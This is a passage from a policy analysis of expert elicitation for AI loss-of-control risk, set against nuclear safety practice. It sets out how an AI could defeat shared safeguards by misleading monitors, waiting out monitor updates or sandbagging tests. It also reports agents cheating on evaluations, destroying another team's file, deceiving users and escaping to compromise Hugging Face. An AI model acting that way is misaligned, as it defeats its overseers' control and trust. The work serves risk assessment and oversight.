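Including generalist forecasters could make a panel more independent, because they don't usually depend on AI companies or safety funders for their careers. They also have more practice with probabilities than most engineers. If a panel has six specialists and six forecasters, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between the groups, it is equivalent to about 3.4 independent experts. Twelve specialists with the same 0.5 correlation are equivalent to about 1.8.

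Superforecasters would share some of the specialists' errors, because they learn about AI largely from what specialists write. They also form a community of their own, and those in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did. The NRC requires experts to have the knowledge their role calls for, which would probably keep most superforecasters from giving estimates on a technical panel. They could still question the specialists' reasoning, or give a separate estimate for the organisers to publish alongside the specialists' estimate. If the two estimates were far apart, a regulator would have reason not to rely on either.

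### Possible remedies

**An independent body could choose the panel.** A regulator or a national academy of sciences would have less reason than a developer to favour a particular answer. It would still have to choose from the same small field, and it would need rules about candidates' funding. METR refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Transformer reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies, and that several safety nonprofits have no published policy on donations from those companies' employees. If Anthropic's staff donate billions of dollars to the field, a strict rule could disqualify many of the remaining candidates.

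**The organiser could balance opposing camps.** This prevents either side from controlling the discussion and brings out disagreements, as in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. But a panel with equal numbers of sceptics and worried researchers doesn't represent a field in which one view is much more common. Two camps may also leave out important groups. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that, after Coxon's resignation, security experts argued that known AI incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic, a position that doesn't fit neatly into either camp.

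**Experts could publish their reasons.** An expert with a conflict of interest may still have a sound argument, and other people can check it if it is published. Fortune (2026) criticised Coxon for providing no emails, screenshots or specific examples of companies ignoring warning signs, and Axios called the insiders' warnings impossible to validate. The same standard should apply to an insider who says the risk is negligible. Written reasons can't reveal every motive, though, and an expert may settle on a number first and find the reasons later. Some of the most relevant evidence is also confidential.

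Letting panellists without ties to a developer examine its newest models, test results and incident records would reduce the organiser's need to rely on the developer's own staff. The developer would have to give up control over what they saw, because a panel shown only favourable tests could honestly give an estimate that is far too low. Confidentiality agreements would need to leave panellists free to publish their estimates and criticise the company. Even then, an error in the tests could affect the whole panel, because everyone would be relying on the same records. Giving some panellists the means to run their own tests would reduce that risk.

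## Eliciting the parts of a risk model instead of the final probability

Experts who disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe might still agree about how often a particular monitoring system misses an act of sabotage. Nuclear analysts usually ask for such component estimates and combine them in an event tree, which starts with an initiating event and branches on whether each later step succeeds or fails.

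Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply once every 20 years. Its backup generators fail 1 time in 200, and its operators then fail to restore power in time 1 time in 10. The fuel should then overheat by this route with a yearly probability of 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.000025, or about once in 40,000 years. Accidents that rare can't be estimated by counting them. But grid companies keep records of power cuts, plants test their generators and crews rehearse in simulators, so specialists in each area can base their estimates on data and correct them against it. The work is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) notes that the NRC's 1990 assessment of five American plants needed several hundred experts and several years to estimate hundreds of inputs.

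Validating a risk model takes more than good inputs. An analyst also has to show that the tree includes every important route to the accident and allows for failures that happen together. The best evidence is a prediction that comes true. A reactor model that predicts how often the fuel overheats also predicts how often a plant loses both outside power and one of its generators, and operators can count those events. If the model gets these earlier steps right over many reactor-years, there is reason to trust it somewhat, even though the last step, from those failures to overheated fuel, remains untested.

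### SaferAI's method and its trials

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempt to bring this approach to AI. In the methodology that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, the analysts follow six steps:

1. They choose a set of scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does.
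3. They estimate each part for a world without AI.
4. They pick tests of AI ability that bear on each part.
5. They ask experts how each part would change if attackers had an AI system that could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. They draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times over, to get a distribution for the yearly damage.

If several things must all happen for an attack to succeed, the risk model multiplies their probabilities. If either of two methods would be enough, with probabilities a and b, it uses 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so methods with a 20% and a 10% chance give 28% together. In the fifth step, experts estimate how likely an outcome is if AI has a given capability. When a new AI model comes out, analysts can then run the tests on it and look up the answer without reconvening the panel, which is a practical advantage over a bottom-line forecast.

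SaferAI first tried the fifth step in a two-hour online workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The experts estimated a single component, the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company succeeds in creating malware. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI. The experts saw five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and gave a new estimate for each one, assuming that it was the hardest puzzle the group's AI system could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve each of the five.

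The organisers invited 20 people, and seven answered every question. The organisers removed the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating, which left some puzzles with only five estimates. On average, the experts thought that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

That last range was wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed after working from the same materials. On the fourth puzzle, one group's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%, and the other group's were both 33%. Members of the higher group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill and would gain a lot from an AI system that could solve such puzzles. Members of the lower group thought that writing real malware is much messier than solving a puzzle. Discussion narrowed the differences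 inside each group, with one expert moving from 40% to 55%, but the gap between the groups remained. Sceptics and worried researchers have the same kind of disagreement about extinction, but an experiment could settle the one about malware. Researchers could give some people an AI assistant, give others none and compare what they manage to build.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then applied all six steps to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. These nine gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, because its ten inputs at five levels of AI ability required about 50 estimates from each person in each of two rounds. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers,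 than about probabilities. One gave a figure a third the size of the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked that baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

For the other eight scenarios, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) answered as five invented security experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers. In the ransomware scenario, which both kinds of panel estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened these gaps, and in some cases the humans' estimate of how much AI increased the total damage was more than ten times the language model's.

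In the models, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. The decreases arose partly because the language model gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the most expensive outcomes. Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

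For one scenario, SaferAI tested a reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and he disputed all three. This suggests he was paying attention and knew the field, though a reviewer can only catch errors that look wrong to him. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong, and they want to register predictions before other researchers run experiments. One of their ransomware models predicts a large rise in attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data once AI systems master BountyBench, a test built from real software flaws. Security firms could check whether that rise happens, but they would struggle to prove that AI caused it.

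### Language models as panellists

A panel of language models costs so little that an analyst could elicit estimates for thousands of components. Lorenz and Fritz tested how accurate such panels are. They gave five copies of a model different specialist roles, such as malware engineer or intelligence analyst, and asked them to predict an AI agent's score on a hacking test from the scores of other agents. Across three tests, the predictions of panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Their typical error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, the panels lost most of their predictive skill, so their accuracy had depended on prior information about particular models.

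The panellists were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the test.

Lorenz and Fritz also reran three human elicitations. In SaferAI's malware study, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from the higher human group by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by nearly 17. On melting ice sheets, the language models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts'. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of the payment, but four of the five model panellists in each panel started from the product of the two numbers. The researchers found the mistake in the panellists' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, which an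 NRC panel would have had to reconvene to do. The new estimates were much closer to the humans'.

The five roles added little independence. After one round of feedback, panellists running on the same model differed by only 0.5 points on average, while the same role on two different models still differed by 4.4. Such a panel should probably count as little more than one expert. As with human experts, its accuracy on ordinary percentages is no guide to its accuracy on probabilities near one in a million. On loss of control, the panellists would also be judging how likely systems like themselves are to escape, and a model with hidden goals would have a reason to give low estimates.

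### Models of loss of control itself

Murray and colleagues think their method would work for loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Unlike crime, loss of control has no historical baseline to start from, so every number has to come from another source.

Most attempts build on Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which is also the basis for the six-step model in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned the premises into an interactive model and added estimates from reviewers recruited by Open Philanthropy. The reviewers' median was 9.15%, but their answers varied widely, and a few left premises blank because they rejected the six-premise breakdown. A curve fitted to their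 answers implies that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%.

The breakdown does show where the reviewers disagreed. Nearly all of them thought that a takeover by misaligned AI would be an existential catastrophe, but their estimates of whether the necessary kind of AI would be feasible in time were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100%. The model records these opinions clearly but has no data to correct them. Its designers recognised this and let users mix in broader arguments that don't depend on the six premises, such as the fate of species that lost their place to more capable ones.

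A preprint posted in June 2026 looks much more like a nuclear assessment. It sets out six threats that could lead to loss of control, including deceptive AI and failed off switches, and gives each one two or three barriers. For deception, it multiplies a 20% chance that the threat arises by the chances that three barriers fail (60%, 50% and 45%) to get 2.7%. The six threats add up to about 12%. With uncertainty included, the median is 12.8% by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. Spread evenly over the period, the median is about 1 in 320 per year, or roughly 3,000 times the one-in-a-million target.

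The result deserves very little weight as evidence for or against such a target. The authors repeatedly concede in their notes that they had no direct source for a number and inferred it from general remarks. They derived an 18% chance of power-seeking AI partly from a survey's 5% estimate for extinction, then counted the model's agreement with expert surveys in its favour. The interval is narrow because the simulation varied every input separately, so high and low draws cancelled out. When the authors moved all six threat probabilities together, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%.

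The paper also assumes that barriers fail independently. If the barriers on each route overlapped as much as possible, so that all of them failed whenever the best one did, the same inputs would give about 38%. The paper contains an outright error too. It gives loss of control an average severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale and concludes that safeguards would contain most of the harm, but its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance that loss of control happens. Dividing 1.85 by 12.8% gives a severity of about 14, which is above the scale's maximum of 10.

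### Six safeguards and a shared cause

A developer could use the same arithmetic to reach a probability of one in a million. Suppose an AI system tries to escape human control once a year, and six safeguards are meant to stop it: an isolated computer, a filter on network traffic, limits on passwords, an automatic monitor, human reviewers and an off switch. Suppose also that each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

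Now suppose that some shared cause defeats all six safeguards 1% of the time, and that they fail independently the rest of the time. The chance of escape is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.010001,

or about 1 in 100. That is 10,000 times the target, and nearly all of it comes from a term that the original calculation left out. Doubling the number of safeguards would barely help.

| Chance of a shared cause | Six safeguards | Twelve safeguards |
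|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Experts who studied each safeguard separately would have little chance of noticing the shared cause. It raises each safeguard's failure rate only from 10% to 10.9%, and telling those rates apart would take several thousand trials. Testing all six together works far better, since 300 joint trials would have a 95% chance of producing at least one in which all six fail. But those trials would have to include the shared cause, whatever it is.

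In a reactor, the shared cause of failures might be an earthquake or a flood, and engineers can respond by putting the backup generators in separate buildings. With AI, the shared cause could be the system that the safeguards are meant to contain. An AI system good enough at finding software flaws to break out of an isolated computer might use the same skill on the network filter, the monitor and the off switch. One that can mislead an automatic monitor could also mislead human reviewers, especially if they rely on the monitor's summaries. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, it may have the same blind spots. Unlike a flood, an AI system could also wait to act until a safeguard is down, such as when the monitoring software is being updated.

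A capable system could also corrupt the estimates. If it recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging, the developer will underestimate what it can do against every safeguard at once. Murray and colleagues treat sandbagging and testers not trying hard enough as a massive common cause of underestimation. They expect its probability to outweigh every other parameter once analysts include it, but their own cyber models assume that the test results are accurate.

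### Routes the model leaves out

The six-safeguard calculation covers only an AI system that has to get past all six. An employee might copy the system to an unprotected computer, a foreign government might steal it, or another developer might build something similar with only two safeguards. Each of these adds to the total probability of catastrophe, so leaving any out makes the estimate too low.

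Risk analysts sometimes add a "leak" term to a model, a probability assigned to everything they haven't modelled. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they had not included every path. They had also cut an illustrative 560 combinations of attacker, target and method down to a small set, favouring kinds of attack that were already common. That selection is sensible for studying next year's ransomware, but if a model gave a probability of one in a million, a leak of 1 in 10,000 would be a hundred times larger than the model's estimate.

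Analysts can overlook safeguards as well as routes to catastrophe. But as with flawed arguments, correcting the mistake can raise an estimate this small far more than it can lower it.

### Does splitting the question improve the answer?

Smaller questions are easier when experts know more about the parts than about the whole, but they don't always. Murray and colleagues give the example of whether a state's hackers could get into a network. An expert can answer from the record of past break-ins, without knowing how each one worked. If the analyst splits the question further, the expert has to picture a particular method and will leave others out. Another expert may picture a different method, and multiplying their answers may give the probability of an attack that neither of them believes in. SaferAI therefore stops splitting where data exist on the outcome of a step but not on the ways of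 reaching it.

The AI studies give better evidence that splitting a question exposes mistakes than that it produces accurate totals. Splitting the question revealed the confusion over ransom payments and the dispute over what hacking puzzles measure, which a single figure for yearly damage would have hidden. None of these studies compared a total built from elicited parts with what later happened.

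A common objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a low number simply because there are many steps. Suppose an expert feels fairly confident about every step and gives each one 70%. The result is 34% if the analyst divides the event into three steps, 12% with six and 1.4% with twelve, although the event is the same. A developer who wanted a low figure could keep adding steps.

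Strictly speaking, the error is in the experts' answers. If an analyst splits each of three 70% steps into two, the expert should give each smaller step a probability of about 84%, assuming the earlier ones have happened, which keeps the total at 34%. For this reason, SaferAI asks its experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. But it takes unusual discipline to give increasingly high probabilities as the steps get smaller, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests using fewer steps instead. It would reduce Carlsmith's six premises to roughly three questions: when advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make safe, and how likely a takeover is if it isn't safe.

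Multiplying probabilities can also produce a high risk just because the model lists what must go right for people to survive, as concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration tended to do. Adding uncertainty to each of Carlsmith's premises cut the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. With a list of conditions for survival, the same uncertainty would raise the median risk. People don't raise this objection to the model of the reactor's power supply, because its operators have counted how often the generators fail.

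### Which parts can be measured now

Some components of loss of control now have data. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's own safety tests. Under loss of control, it includes the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

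Government testers have found the same behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives 14.1% as the highest rate among five models on hacking tasks. These rates can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. The rates also depend on how well testers search for cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, used software to search records of earlier tests and had people confirm each case of successful cheating, but warns that it may have missed some.

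More serious incidents have happened outside test scoring. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI agents left their intended environment in 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI paused parts of its development. METR collects cases in which agents overstepped their instructions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* counts 25 that also involved deception, including five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

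These events could serve as precursors, which are lesser, more frequent events on the path to a catastrophe. A cracked weld, for example, is a precursor of a pipe break. The table lists the steps in one possible route to loss of control and the evidence available on each.

| Step | What people can measure | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks rules to reach a goal | Cheating rates in tests | Whether the rates hold in real use, and whether cheating on a task has anything to do with seeking power |
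| It hides what it did | Tests of deception, records of incidents | How much deception nobody has noticed |
| It gets out of its environment | Disclosed escapes, trials against safeguards | How many escapes go undisclosed, and what future systems could do |
| It copies itself and keeps running | Tests of self-replication | Whether the copies would survive a determined effort to shut them down |
| People can't regain control | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

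Researchers are adding to the middle column. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, covers tests of strategic deception, self-replication and agents that change for the worse as they build up their own memories. METR judges that some recorded incidents came close in severity to what an agent would need to set up a minimal operation outside human control, but that keeping it running through a high-priority shutdown effort is well beyond what agents have shown they can do. The second judgement is reassuring about the systems METR has observed, but it will need revising as new ones appear.

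For a cracked weld, engineers can calculate how fast the crack will grow and how much pressure the remaining metal can bear. No comparable theory connects an agent that cheats on a storage task with one that people can't switch off. If AI agents carried out a billion tasks a year and cheated on 0.8% of them, there would be 8 million cases of cheating a year. To keep the risk from this route alone below the one-in-a-million target, the chance that any one case leads to loss of control would have to be less than 1 in 8 trillion, or less than 1 in 628 trillion at the highest measured rate of cheating. The true chance may be far smaller than either figure, because almost all cheating is trivial, but experts would have to estimate it by judgement.

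## How much weight regulators could give an elicited figure

A regulator who receives a panel's estimate has to decide how much weight to give it beside test results, incident records and the developer's own safety argument. The NRC left decision-making under uncertainty, including this question, out of its 2024 elicitation guidance. But in the same guidance it addresses staff who review licence applications, who often use their own judgement without stating it. For the most critical systems, such as those that shut down a reactor in an emergency, the NRC tells them to ask the company for more information rather than let judgement stand in for missing evidence or weak reasoning in the application.

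The warning concerns reviewers rather than expert panels, but it should also apply to an applicant who fills a gap with a panel's opinions. Elicited figures can still influence major decisions. The NRC used a panel's estimates of how often pipes break as a basis for proposing new emergency cooling rules that were less demanding for the largest and rarest breaks. Those experts could draw on decades of records of cracks and leaks.

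### Practical elimination

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a stricter test for the worst reactor accidents. Designers must "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that could release a lot of radioactivity, or release it too early to protect people nearby, if no reasonable measure could limit the consequences. They can do this by showing either that the sequence is physically impossible or, "with a high level of confidence", that it is extremely unlikely.

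The IAEA prefers proof that an accident is physically impossible, but says this works only in very specific cases. The laws of nature must prevent the accident, so the proof can't depend on a pump that has to start or an operator who has to act. Most AI safeguards would fail this condition. A monitor has to be running and someone has to press the off switch, so neither could support a claim that loss of control is physically impossible.

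A developer would therefore have to show that loss of control is extremely unlikely. For this second kind of proof, the IAEA wants engineering analysis first and probabilities in support, and says the case "cannot be approached only by probabilistic means". Meeting a numerical target doesn't excuse reactor designers from further analysis or from adding reasonable protection. They must design the containment building to cope with melted fuel, however unlikely they think melting is. If they use probabilities, they must check that their model is valid for the purpose and that the combined probability of all accident sequences stays within the target.

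An elicited figure of one in a million for loss of control would fall well short of this. It would be the main evidence instead of a supplement, and nobody has validated a model that could produce it.

Some reactor parts pose a similar problem, because they almost never fail but would cause a severe accident if they did. For a large pressure vessel, the IAEA relies on proof of high quality at every stage, from design and manufacture to regular inspection in service. An AI developer could likewise document how it trained and tested a model. But AI researchers are still working out how to recognise a dangerous goal, whereas vessel inspectors already know what a dangerous crack looks like.

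### Caps on claims for software

Nuclear regulators also cap the reliability a company can claim for its software, whatever its engineers believe. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets the cap for any single computer-based safety system at one failure in 10,000 demands (10^-4), where a demand is an occasion on which the plant needs the system to act.

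ONR's main reason is that computer systems are too complex for traditional methods of estimating reliability. They are also vulnerable to design mistakes, which every copy of a program shares. Testing can support only limited claims about reliability. To show a failure rate of 10^-4 with 99% confidence, a company needs about 46,000 realistic tests without a failure. By the same arithmetic, a rate of 10^-6 would take about 4.6 million.

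A company can sometimes use a lower figure than the cap allows as a best estimate in its overall risk model, if it can justify that figure to inspectors. ONR also accepts that better software engineering might one day support a stronger claim. The cap is a limit on what people can currently demonstrate, and some systems may well be more reliable than that.

ONR also expects companies without a robust justification to claim a failure rate no lower than about three in every ten demands. To claim a lower rate, they must show that they built the system to a high standard and that independent specialists have searched it for faults.

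Regulators elsewhere take a similar view. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), written by eleven organisations from nine countries in the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, calls for "extreme caution" about any claim below 10^-4 for a single system. It says that estimates of software reliability usually come from expert judgement, based on operating experience or good engineering practice, so the caution applies partly to expert judgement. The task force says its positions also apply to AI used in nuclear plants.

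ONR also forbids companies to reach a low figure by combining weak systems. Four systems that each fail one time in ten don't count as one system that fails one time in 10,000. Multiplying the failure rates of the six AI safeguards in the earlier example, each one in ten, to get one in a million would break the same rule. ONR would normally allow a set of low-quality systems a combined claim of only about one in ten, which is 100,000 times weaker.

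A reactor can still reach very low accident frequencies under these caps, because its safety doesn't depend on software alone. Suppose a computerised protection system has to respond to a fault once every ten years, and fails one time in 10,000. That gives one failure in 100,000 years. Adding a simple non-computerised backup that fails one time in 100, independently of the first system, reduces this to one failure in 10 million years. Where a plant needs several different systems for its most important safety functions, ONR expects one of them to work without a computer. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably cutting the power, which works only while people know where the system is running.

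### What AI rules and company frameworks ask for

AI regulators have no comparable rules about how low a claimed probability can be. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow the European Commission's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks each company to describe and justify its own criteria for accepting a risk, including a series of risk tiers, but doesn't set a maximum probability.

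According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the code requires companies to state the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative terms. One company could therefore write "very low" where another writes "one in a million".

The code explicitly allows collective judgement for one purpose. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached, and they can use forecasts and surveys to do it. They must also state their assumptions and uncertainties. These estimates concern timing and don't show that a risk is acceptable. The code's preamble also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists lack the data to assess fully, which is hard to reconcile with approving a model because a panel thinks disaster is very unlikely.

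Companies' own frameworks give elicited probabilities an even smaller role. Murray and colleagues looked at the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in late 2025 and found thresholds for what a model can do, with safeguards for each threshold, but none for the risk itself. Under such a framework, a company might tighten its security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, without estimating the probability of an attack. A developer that gave a regulator a figure of one in a million would be doing more than these frameworks require, and the regulator would have no agreed standard for judging that figure.

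### Explicit numbers and false assurance

Supporters of elicitation argue that a regulator who approves a model without using a number has still judged its risk acceptable, and that nobody can dispute an unwritten estimate. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood…*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. They recommend wider use of structured elicitation and point out that people who give subjective probabilities have to set out their reasons, which others can then challenge. Murray and colleagues argue similarly that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing happens, its makers know it needs fixing, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

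Beard and colleagues also describe a dispute over the chance that experiments on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby made one estimate, and the virologist Ron Fouchier made another. Both sides used the same simple model, which multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, but their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million. Readers could see from the inputs where the two sides disagreed, but not who was right. A regulator who had seen only one of the estimates would not have known how much it depended on disputed inputs.

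Critics worry that a number can be more persuasive than its evidence justifies. In a summary for ministers, a panel's estimate of one in a million looks the same as one based on a long series of tests. Officials may quote the panel's figure without its assumptions, or keep relying on it after the developer has replaced the model. Lohn quotes Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, who says that some current approaches to risk are "simply misguiding the decision-maker in many cases". Low figures are more dangerous than high ones because they give people a reason to stop looking for problems.

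The argument for explicit numbers is convincing for component estimates. If an expert says a monitor misses 20% of sabotage attempts, anyone with access to the monitor can run trials to check. The critics have the better case on one-in-a-million estimates of overall catastrophe risk, because no one can test them.

### Using estimates in one direction only

A regulator could try to avoid false assurance by treating a high estimate as enough to block a developer's plans, but never treating a low one as enough to approve them. The caps on reliability claims for nuclear software already work somewhat like this. An engineer who thinks a protection system will fail once in 100 demands can't claim a failure probability of 10^-4, but one who thinks it will fail once in a million demands can't claim a probability below 10^-4 either.

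Regulators have good reason to treat high and low estimates differently. Even a small chance that a high estimate is right can lift the overall risk well above one in a million, just as a small chance that a safety argument is flawed can. A regulator therefore has to be almost certain that a low estimate is right before relying on it.

In its strictest form, where one panellist's high estimate is enough to block a project, the rule would reward alarmism. Suppose each of 12 experts independently has a 5% chance of giving an unjustifiably high estimate, whether from bias, a misread question or a wish to stop the project. The chance that at least one does is 46%. With 30 experts it is 79%, so a larger panel would block more safe projects. Campaigners and rival developers would also have a strong incentive to get a sympathetic expert onto the panel.

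The regulator could block only when at least three of the 12 experts give a high estimate. That would cut the chance of a mistaken block to about 2%, if the experts' errors were unrelated. But one or two experts who had spotted a real danger could then no longer trigger a block on their own.

A better solution is for a high estimate to trigger an investigation. The expert would have to explain how the catastrophe could happen and what evidence would change her mind, and the regulator would then ask the developer for that evidence. This works when someone can obtain the evidence. Within weeks, testers could disprove a claim that a monitor misses half of all sabotage attempts, but the developer has no comparable way to answer a claim that AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation this century.

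Some technologies can pass because they have better evidence than a panel's opinion. The physicists who defended the Large Hadron Collider could cite evidence from cosmic rays. Drug companies can run trials, although trials don't show that a risk is anywhere near as low as one in a million.

Nuclear power is a harder case because reactor risk models depend partly on elicited inputs, such as human error rates, and some of those inputs are low. If regulators rejected every low estimate from experts, they would have trouble licensing reactors too. The rule makes more sense if it applies only to bottom-line estimates and allows component estimates that people can check against data.

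A new technology also has no operating record before it is used. Engineers often deal with this by first using it where a failure would do little harm, then expanding its use as the evidence improves. An AI developer could similarly test a model in isolation, give it to a few users, and release it widely only if nothing went wrong. This would reveal many ordinary failures, but it would not come close to demonstrating a risk as low as one in a million per year, and a model that behaves well under tight restrictions might behave differently with more freedom.

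Advanced AI would therefore fail a one-way test set at one in a million, and the regulator wouldn't need a new panel to show it. Even the least worried member of the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave an estimate about 300 times the target. People who share that group's worries may think a ban is the right result. Others will object that the rule counts the harm from approving a dangerous system but ignores the harm from blocking a safe one, such as delayed medical discoveries. No panel can settle that disagreement by estimating probabilities. A government that adopts the rule should admit that it amounts to a ban until much better evidence exists.

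### Alternatives to a single probability

Some of these problems come from asking experts for just one number. The table uses invented figures to show five ways a panel could report on loss of control.

| Form of answer | Example | Comparison with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 1 in a million per year | Equal to the target |
| Belief and Plausibility | Belief of 1 in 10 million, Plausibility of 90% | Little evidence for a catastrophe, but little to rule one out |
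| Interval | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000 per year | The upper end is 1,000 times the target |
| Order-of-magnitude band | The lowest band, "1 in 10,000 per year or less" | Too coarse to show whether the risk meets the target |
| Upper bound | At most 1 in 1,000 per escape attempt | With one attempt a year, 1,000 times the target |

Lohn proposes two measures, belief and plausibility, for risks that people know little about. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. The gap between them represents ignorance.

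Two experts could both put the yearly probability of losing control at one in a million but differ in how much they admit they don't know. The first gives almost all her weight to evidence that it won't happen, so her Belief and Plausibility are both one in a million. The second gives a weight of 0.1 to evidence that it won't happen, one ten-millionth to evidence that it will, and 0.9 to ignorance. The ratio between her first two weights is still one in a million, so her probability is the same, but her Plausibility is 90%. A regulator could be somewhat reassured by the first expert's answer, but hardly at all by the second's.

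The method gets less clear when an analyst combines experts' judgments. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of their weight is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives about 4% for both measures, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that these rules can produce strange results, and that experts have had more practice with ordinary probabilities. The measures would be hard to use as a legal limit. But officials could easily follow Lohn's main advice, which is to ask how strong the evidence is for and against an event whenever they ask for its probability.

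**Intervals.** SaferAI already asks its experts for a range as well as a best guess. A regulator could compare the top of the range with the target, so that a low best guess wouldn't be enough if the experts were very uncertain. But experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and a panel that wanted a project to go ahead could narrow them further.

Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that sorts likelihoods into broad bands spanning orders of magnitude. An expert might choose between "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000" and "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100" without claiming more precision than they have. Bands don't help an expert who can't tell one in 100,000 from one in 10 million. A regulator could address this by making the lowest band "1 in 10,000 or less", which would act as a cap like the one on nuclear software.

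**Upper bounds.** A panel could instead report the highest probability consistent with the data. If safeguards stopped all 3,000 realistic escape attempts in trials, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate would be about 1 in 1,000 per attempt. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts a similar bound on the risk of such attacks. A regulator could then see how much of a claim comes from data. Here, the developer would still have to justify the remaining factor of 1,000 in some other way, and the bound would cover only attempts like those in the trials.

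Experts could also say that they can't answer. The European Food Safety Authority's *Inconclusive assessment* explains that scientists can declare an assessment inconclusive, for example when the law demands a plain yes or no and they can't give one. It also says that decision-makers should set the level of "practical certainty", the probability close enough to 0 or 100% to treat as certain. An AI regulator could divide the work the same way. Legislators would set the target, and the panel would judge whether the evidence is good enough to say if a system meets it.

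Legislators would have to decide in advance what happens after an inconclusive answer. If the developer could release the system anyway, it would benefit from having collected too little evidence. If it had to wait, it would bear the burden of producing better evidence.
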